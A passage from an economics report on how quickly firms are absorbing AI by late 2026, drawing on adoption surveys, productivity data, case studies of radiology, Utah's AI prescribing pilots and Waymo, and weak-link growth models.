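Much of what delayed electricity does not apply to AI. A cotton mill far from a power line could not buy electricity, whereas an office with an internet connection can start using a new model the day it is released. The office can pay by the month, so it needs less capital than a mill that had to buy motors and wiring. The developer can also improve the model for every customer at once, while AT&T had to install new switches exchange by exchange.

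Firms may also have done some of the reorganising already. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) finds that American firms pushed into more remote work by competition for staff during the pandemic later sought more workers with generative AI skills. A rise of 10 percentage points in the remote share of their job advertisements raised the share mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points. Remote work had forced these firms to invest in online systems and technical staff that they could reuse for AI. This implies that firms without those investments start further behind. Job advertisements don't, however, capture employees who simply start using a chatbot.

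AT&T's experience is a reason for caution, because its machines also arrived on an existing network. The company already had the wires, customers and electricity, but it still had to change its numbering, billing and staffing. A hospital or bank that automates one central task today faces the same kind of work. Know-how also spreads less easily over the internet than software does. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) finds that American firms became more productive by hiring AI workers from companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly, but gained little by hiring them from other companies.

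Economists trying to explain slow adoption also tend to choose technologies that spread slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century because doctors could prescribe them without changing how they worked. American farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly for the same reason, once varieties suited to local conditions were available. AI tools that fit into an existing job, such as those that flag suspicious card payments, may spread at a similar pace.

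Electricity took about thirty years to become cheap and widely available, and factories then took another ten to fifteen to realise most of the gains. Automatic switching took almost thirty years to become good enough for AT&T, and then about twenty to reach 60% of the system. If AI can skip most of the first period because the networks exist and the models already do useful work, these cases suggest that large users will need roughly one or two decades for uses that require reorganisation, rather than the forty or ninety years that people often quote. This estimate rests on only two cases, and small users could take much longer, as small telephone exchanges did.

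The speed of AI progress could raise or lower that estimate. More capable systems might do some of the reorganising themselves. But a factory owner who installed unit drive in 1925 could expect the layout to remain suitable for decades, whereas a firm that spends two years rebuilding its work around today's models may need a different design for the next ones. Some firms will wait for that reason, even if they have the money and staff to begin now.

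## How far have firms absorbed AI by late 2026?

Depending on the survey, a quarter or almost nine tenths of organisations use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in who answers and what counts as use.

### What each survey counts

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large, representative sample of businesses, including very small ones, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026), and Yu and colleagues report that about 10% said yes in October 2025. It now asks about any business function, and the share was about 18% by the end of 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Most of that increase must come from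 the new wording, because few businesses can have started using AI in two months.

Answers to the new question do show growth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% for December 2025 to early May 2026, and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 25.0% in December.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* polls employees, who may use AI whether or not their employer has adopted it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 1,719 people about their organisations by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. More than a third of those organisations had over $1 billion in revenue. Yu and colleagues used a language model to score S&P 500 companies from their annual reports. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity,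 and the Workforce*, asked 734 American finance executives what their firms spend.

| What it measures | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI tools | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Any use, by businesses | 25.0% of US establishments | December 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Any use, by workers | 53% of US employees, at least a few times a year | August 2026 | Gallup |
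| Frequent use | 32% of US employees, at least a few times a week | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Daily use | 16% of US employees | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Use in production | 21% of S&P 500 firms, including 11% with AI deeply integrated | 2025 | Yu and colleagues |
| Spending | $258 per employee at the median large US firm | Planned for 2026 | Baslandze and colleagues |
| Effect on profit | 37% of respondents report at least some, about the same as in 2025 | May–June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |

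### How a quarter of firms can employ half the users

Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. Ten large firms employ 55 people each, and 90 small firms employ five each. Eight of the large firms and 17 of the small ones use AI, so a quarter of all firms use it. Those 25 firms employ 525 people, of whom 350 use AI at work. At the other firms, 180 of the 475 workers use a chatbot on their own initiative. In total, 53% of workers use AI. If nine of the 25 firms can trace any profit to AI, that is 36% of the firms that use it but only 9% of all firms.

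The real figures differ for the same reasons. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025. The share was higher when weighted by employment, at 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The paper also found workers using AI at some firms that had not formally adopted it. Most firms that had adopted it used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT.

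The flat profit figure is more surprising, because firms' use of AI deepened. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, while the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. A firm can use more AI without earning more if its staff spend the saved time on less valuable work, or if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers, in which case the economy still benefits.

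### Who is spending the money

AI is still a small expense for most firms. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on it in 2026, about a dollar per working day. Small firms planned to spend more per employee, $357, but the median small firm's total was only $12,500. Most of the spending at both large and small firms was on subscriptions, services and training. Few firms were buying equipment.

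The companies that build AI and its data centres spend far more. According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg, worldwide AI-related capital spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2026. In the United States, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP.

This construction boom accounts for part of AI's effect on employment so far. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in construction. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The layoff count leaves out jobs that firms stopped filling, and the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

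### What has changed for workers

The most detailed evidence on workers comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

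By December 2024, two years after that release, adopters' earnings and hours had not measurably diverged from those of other workers. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains showed no measurable effect. Employment of young workers had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

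The content of jobs had changed more than pay. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers. Some of them would presumably have moved for better pay anyway, and too few adopters changed occupation to affect the average.

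Output can rise without a change in pay or hours. If a chatbot lets an accountant finish reports 20% faster, the employer may keep the benefit, or the accountant may spend the saved time improving the reports. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check for such gains because the Danish company accounts available to them ended in 2022. The people they studied also used the chatbots of 2024, and today's systems can carry out much longer tasks without help.

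### What firms have gained

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, 69% of firms used AI. But 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

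Baslandze and colleagues calculated that AI had raised revenue per employee by a small amount, about 0.6%, in 2025, based on the changes in revenue and headcount that finance executives attributed to it. When asked directly, the executives gave a higher figure, 1.8% on average according to the trade publication HR Dive. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that some benefits, such as better products, had not yet increased revenue. The executives may also have overestimated the gain, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

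Experiments show much larger effects. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research up to September 2025 and found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experimental studies tested simple, well-defined tasks.

A large gain on one task can become a small one for a firm. Suppose AI saves 20% of the time on certain tasks, and daily users spend a quarter of their week on those tasks. Each daily user then saves 5% of the week. If 16% of the staff are daily users, the firm saves 0.8% of its total working time. Its output rises by less than that if people fill the saved time with less useful work. A 20% gain in an experiment is therefore consistent with a 0.6% gain in a company's results.

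Employees also report that AI has helped their own work more than it has changed their organisations. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits are concentrated in individual tasks.

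Firms seem to underestimate how soon they will use AI and overestimate how soon it will change their workforce. The latest Census figure for AI use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. These errors are a reason to be cautious about the forecast in the four-country survey, where executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The gain could still be larger if models get much better.

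### Has AI raised national productivity?

American output per hour has been growing quickly, and some economists credit AI. The research arm of the job-listings company Indeed saw an "emerging structural shift" in the figures for the second quarter of 2026 and listed early effects of AI among the possible causes (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026).

Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment or when firms use their staff and machines more intensively. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publish a measure that removes both effects. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

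That is strong evidence against a broad, AI-driven rise in efficiency by early 2026, but weaker evidence that firms were gaining nothing. The San Francisco measure is the growth left after economists subtract everything they can count, so a single year's figure is unreliable. The J-curve may also be holding the measure down.

The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. On average, adoption that was 10 percentage points higher went with productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year faster. But differences in adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the speedup in national productivity growth. Industries that adopted AI early, such as software, may also have been growing more productive for other reasons.

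### Deployment or diffusion?

Both sides of the argument over speed can cite these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users as a measure of diffusion, can point out that 53% of employees ever use AI at work but only 16% use it daily.

Those who expect rapid diffusion answer that workers don't have to wait for their institutions. Humlum and Vestergaard write that workers have taken up chatbots faster than any other new technology. Even at Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers in the exposed occupations had used one for work. But only about 7% there used one daily, compared with 28% at workplaces that encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training. Workplaces that offered this support may have attracted more enthusiastic users, so the support may explain only part of the difference. Still,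 without their employer's support, workers seem to find it easier to start using AI than to make it part of their daily work.

Revenue is better evidence of rapid diffusion than sign-ups are, because customers don't keep paying for something they tried once and forgot. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is a lot for two companies whose main products are so new, but it equals only about 0.3% of American GDP, and many of their customers are outside America. Revenue can understate AI's importance, since customers may gain far more than they pay, or overstate it, since firms subscribe before they know whether the tool will help.

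Historians can measure the spread of electricity by the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which shows how much of the work electricity did. Nobody has an equally good measure for AI. A business that used a chatbot once in two weeks and one that runs its customer service on AI both count towards the 25%. The share of working time that involves AI would be more informative, and the executives' 1.5 hours a week suggests it was still low at the start of 2026.

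The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how deeply firms had absorbed AI by 2026, but it doesn't show that the next stages will take decades. The share of businesses using AI grew by about seven percentage points in a year, and the share of S&P 500 firms using it in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

### Software and everyone else

Software companies are far ahead of most others. More than 60% of American computing and publishing firms use AI, according to Lichtenberg, compared with 25% of all establishments. Yu and colleagues found a wider gap in the annual reports they scored.

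| S&P 500 industry, 2025 | No mention of using AI | In specific products or processes | Deeply integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| Commercial and professional services | 7% | 43% | 14% |
| Banks | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| Utilities | 48% | 35% | 0% |

The remaining firms were exploring AI or using it in production without deep integration. Technology companies made up about two thirds of the deeply integrated firms.

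Some of this lead reflects what technology companies sell. Meta gets the top score partly because AI ranks the posts in its apps and helps advertisers find customers, which is little evidence of how its accountants work. Gallup avoids this problem by asking employees about their own jobs. Technology still has a large lead, with 44% of its workers using AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in seven other industries.

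Programming suits AI unusually well because a programmer can often test the result in minutes and needs no licence to use a new tool. Software firms also employ people who can connect AI to their existing systems. About a fifth of respondents to the McKinsey survey said their organisations were scaling coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. In the same survey, 32% said they had decided against buying some software because they could now build it themselves. This is an early sign of the change in business software that Narayanan expects to take decades, though deciding against some purchases falls far short of replacing the industry's business model.

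Even in software, faster coding has not always changed the organisation. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that developers on open-source projects, who mostly choose their own tasks, spent less time managing projects and more time writing code. In traditional companies, individuals became more productive but the organisation often barely changed.

Banks may be a better guide to the rest of the economy. They work largely with text and numbers, their staff use AI more than most, and they can afford it. Yet 85% of the large banks were using AI only in specific products or processes, and none had integrated it deeply. The scores don't show how much regulation, old computer systems and caution about errors each contributed.

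### What firms say holds them back

The finance executives whose firms had not invested in AI in 2025 most often cited immature technology, uncertainty about what it could do, untrained staff and privacy concerns. Small and large firms gave similar reasons. The complaints about the technology concern AI's abilities, so this report does not count them as brakes, and better models may already have resolved some of them. Training staff is part of industry integration and will take time whichever model a firm buys.

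Firms that already use AI report different problems, including cost. In the McKinsey survey, a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. Prices per unit of text have fallen, but firms are processing so much more text that their bills have grown. The small group with the largest profits from AI reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents, so cost may become a bigger obstacle as firms use AI more. Nearly three quarters of that group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits the history of factory electrification, but the group contained only 92 respondents, and McKinsey sells help with such redesigns.

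Gallup, which also sells workplace advice, finds that only 26% of American employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it often. Managers may be most supportive where AI is most useful, so better management alone might not raise use by that much.

The finance executives' main reasons don't include differing rules between states or countries, although some of their privacy concerns may be legal ones. They don't include coordination failures either, but a survey like this could easily miss those. For example, a manager who has never considered sharing an AI ordering system with suppliers won't name the suppliers as an obstacle.

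## What has held AI back in medicine and driving?

Medicine and driving give a rough idea of how long each obstacle delayed AI, which surveys can't show, because engineers in both fields had promising systems years ago. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. He was about three years too early for one part of Phoenix, and his prediction was further off everywhere else. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He has since taken his prediction back, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

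### Why there are more radiologists than in 2016

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Their work looked easy to automate because the images are digital and experts often agree on the right answer. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a free model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

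Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists anyway. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, when radiologists' average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group, counted about 37,500 radiologists serving Medicare patients in 2023 and expects the number to grow by about a quarter by 2055.

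Many of the models were less useful than you would expect from their test scores. Most detect a single condition in one type of scan. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that radiologists read. A model's accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data its developers didn't use, sometimes because the scanner is slightly different. So each hospital has to check a model on its own patients before relying on it.

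Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and much of the rest supervising them, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, a radiologist would save 18% of the working day. A 22% rise in the number of scans would fill the saved time, assuming the other work grew in proportion. That is plausible, because the number of scans per insured American grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images. The 36% figure may be too low today, since many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

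American clinics quickly adopted an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, but it didn't help. The FDA approved the software in 1998. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid $7 extra for each screening that used it, and by 2010 clinics were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers studied 43 clinics, those that had introduced the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

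Newer software has overcome much of that technical shortfall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial could drop the second reader for low-risk women. American clinics can't save work in the same way, because they normally use only one radiologist per mammogram and federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every one.

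Some hospital leaders think these rules are now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". But *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, a vendor's article on AuntMinnie, argues that AI isn't ready to replace them on any large scale.

### Approval, payment and liability

The FDA makes it much easier to sell software that assists a doctor than software that works alone. For an assistive tool, the developer only has to show that it performs as well as tools already on the market. For an autonomous one, the developer must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Most developers choose to make assistive tools, but a hospital that buys one still needs a radiologist to read each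 scan.

The FDA has nevertheless allowed AI to diagnose one disease without a doctor since 2018, when it approved IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The software may examine only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. In the EU, the Lithuanian company Oxipit won approval in 2022 for software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

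According to Mousa, a developer that retrains an approved model needs new approval, which keeps products behind the newest AI. The FDA has eased this somewhat by letting developers get some planned changes approved in advance.

Insurers generally pay the same fee for a scan whether or not AI helped to read it, so the hospital has to pay for the software and gains only if it saves staff enough time. One exception is Medicare, which agreed in 2020 to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using a program that spots strokes.

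Liability discourages hospitals, as it does lawyers, from letting AI work alone. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. Many insurers now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, because they fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR addresses the liability problem by promising to pay for harm caused by the software's mistakes if the clinic follows the instructions. Other developers could make the same promise if they trusted their products enough.

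| Date | Step in medical imaging | Main cause of the delay that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FDA approves software that marks mammograms | Technical: it found no extra cancer in ordinary clinics |
| 2017 | CheXNet beats a panel of radiologists in a test | Technical and reorganisation: models do worse at new hospitals, so each hospital must run its own checks |
| 2018 | FDA approves IDx-DR to work without a doctor | Regulation and incentives: strict conditions, and insurers reluctant to cover such tools |
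| 2024 | About half of US radiologists use some AI | Regulation and incentives: a doctor must still read nearly every scan, usually for the same fee |

The requirement that a doctor read scans and the reluctance of insurers now cause most of the delay in letting AI read scans alone. Better technology has done little to change either, though it has removed much of the technical delay for common conditions on clear images.

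### Diagnosing simulated patients

General AI models may not be as narrow as the older radiology tools. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system called MAI-DxO, on which Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible diagnoses and weigh the cost of each test before settling on an answer.

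Microsoft first tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), it diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for general doctors who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for those who could not. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Microsoft also estimated that the system's diagnoses cost between a third and a half as much.

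The comparison is fairer when doctors can use reference materials. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version of Microsoft's system was more than four times as accurate as doctors who worked without books or colleagues. In the new study, doctors with references narrowed the gap to a little over twofold. Specialists would probably narrow it further. They usually handle cases this hard, but Microsoft did not include them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) points out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*. The article also reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, so newer models will probably raise the scores again.

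The study didn't test whether patients would be healthier, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Real patients forget symptoms and skip tests. Many also have nothing seriously wrong, so a system good at finding rare diseases could still cause harm by looking for them too often. A high score for AI alone also doesn't show how well doctors would work with it. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one was clear.

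A Harvard study, also in *Science*, was a more realistic test because it gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But hospitals had already treated those patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care. Microsoft has now arranged a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It announced the first version of MAI-DxO in June 2025, so more than a year passed before it could begin testing whether the system helps patients.

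### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah has gone further than any other American state in letting AI prescribe. State and federal laws normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but a Utah programme lets officials waive state rules for companies with promising AI products. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using a chatbot to renew existing prescriptions there.

Doctronic's chatbot checks the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. It can renew 191 common drugs but no addictive ones, and it can't change a dose. In the first phase a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Later the company will check only a sample.

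Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 720 for renewal. The first doctor to check them agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on the rest. A second doctor approved all but about 22 of those. The system passed the other 280 requests to a doctor, who thought it was too cautious in about 87 of them.

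These figures are encouraging, but Doctronic's own doctors did the checking. The company also didn't report how often two doctors would disagree about the same requests without AI. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. As long as a doctor must approve every renewal, the programme can't save doctors much work.

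Other Utah pilots use similar safeguards. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In October, Nolla Health announced the first pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions, for acne creams. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes directly to up to 500 more, and doctors review each case afterwards. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious side effects and written permission from the state, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

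Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt Doctronic's programme, which the board's head says he learned about from the news. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke says in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene over Doctronic, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it could change its mind. Courts also haven't decided who pays when AI prescribes the wrong drug, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explains in Marketplace's *Utah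 is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy for its AI, which at least gives injured patients someone to claim from.

### Seventeen years of Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

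| Date | Step | Main cause of the delay that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project | Technical |
| October 2017 | Waymo tests cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat | Technical |
| October 2020 | Anyone can take a driverless ride in part of Phoenix | Technical, then regulation: busier streets and permits in San Francisco |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours | Reorganisation: cars, depots and staff for each new city |
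| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public | Technical: roadworks |
| November 2026 | California bars it from freeways | |

Comparing Phoenix with San Francisco helps separate technical delay from regulatory delay. Arizona required almost no special permission, yet Waymo took three years to go from its first driverless tests to a public service. In San Francisco, Waymo needed separate permits to test its cars, carry passengers and charge fares, but it went from its first driverless rides for employees in March 2022 to full paid service in only seventeen months. Waymo was faster in the stricter state because its technology had improved and it had already learned from Phoenix. California took about eight months to decide on the final permit, so regulation probably accounts for less than a year of the eleven to fourteen years Waymo needed to start service in the two cities.

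Better technology therefore removed most of the delay in driving. Waymo's service grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than half a million in November 2026. It is still small compared with Uber, whose customers worldwide made roughly 500 times as many trips and orders a week in late 2025.

Waymo also avoids some of the incentive problems that hold back hospitals. It runs the cars, supplies the software, collects the fares and is responsible for crashes, so it benefits from the improvements it pays for. In radiology, the developer, the hospital, the doctor and the insurer each have different reasons to hesitate. Waymo's passengers only have to use an app much like the ones they already have.

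### How safe are the cars?

Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to a November report in *Fortune*. Waymo chose the method and the benchmark, as well as where and in what weather its cars drive, but these choices can't easily explain such a large difference. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims, which Waymo can't define as it likes, and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25 million miles.

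Neither comparison covers enough miles to show much about deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three over the distance Waymo covered. A difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific weakness. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, although Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided near the construction site. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

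Regulation stopped Waymo's freeway service in California, but the underlying cause was technical. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, although no other state had ordered it to. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that lost the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The pause was the second of its kind that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo can end the ban by improving its software, but a radiology company can't remove the need for a doctor's signature by improving its own.

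A regulator's decision can also last longer than the technical fault that prompted it. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a little over a year later.

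### Did varied local rules slow Waymo or help it start?

Different state rules have probably helped Waymo more than they have hurt it so far. Arizona let it test without a driver before California did, and Waymo could show other states the results. Companies can also move when a state turns them away. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona. The move shifted the risk to Arizona's residents. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, and the governor suspended the company's tests.

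Waymo doesn't need permission from every city. A 2017 Texas law stops cities from regulating driverless cars. In California the state decides, and in 2023 it approved Waymo's expansion in San Francisco over the objections of city officials, who said driverless cars had got in the way of fire engines. Federal standards have been only a minor obstacle, because Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals.

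Other places have stayed closed to driverless cars, partly because of opposition from unions. In Boston, the Teamsters, who represent many professional drivers, supported a 2025 proposal to require a human safety operator in every driverless car. New York's governor proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Unions representing taxi and transport workers had opposed it. Unions have been less successful in California, where the governor vetoed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks.

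Waymo loses little business from being shut out of some cities while it has more open cities than it can serve. It had only about 2,500 cars in late 2025, and a car it couldn't use in Boston could earn fares in Phoenix. The loss will grow as the fleet does, because the closed cities include New York, the country's largest taxi market. People in those cities are already missing out on safer travel if the cars are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest.

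A single national rule might have opened those cities sooner or kept all of them closed. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop states from setting their own performance standards for driverless cars, but the Senate never passed a matching one. If Congress had instead adopted New York's approach nationwide, Waymo could not have opened in Phoenix in 2020.

Utah may become an early testing ground for AI prescribing, as Arizona was for driverless cars. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. But medical companies have less freedom than Waymo had to start in a state with favorable rules, because the FDA can stop a device nationwide.

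## How much can a few slow steps hold back the whole economy?

A slow step, such as a doctor's reading of every scan, holds back the whole economy more when other work can't easily make up for it. In the restaurant with one waiter, a faster oven couldn't make up for the shortage of waiters. Economists use weak-link models to work out what happens when an entire economy depends on steps that other work can't make up for.

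The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix, a table of numbers, almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. In a talk in May 2026, Jones also raised a gloomier possibility, that growth would have slowed without those inventions and AI is only the next one to keep it at 2%.

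### One slow task among many fast ones

Suppose an economy performs an amount Yᵢ of each task i, and each task has a weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Total output is

Y = [Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ were 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task, such as spreadsheet work, would make total output unlimited. That is hard to believe, so weak-link models set σ below 1.

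At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Y = 1/Σ(aᵢ/Yᵢ), which also gives a car's average speed over a journey. If a car covers ten miles at a constant speed and nine of those miles become instant, its average speed rises tenfold but no further, because the last mile still takes as long as before.

If AI could do a share s of equally important tasks in unlimited amounts and at no cost, while everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so free, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Making nine tenths of all tasks free and unlimited would raise output to ten times its current level.

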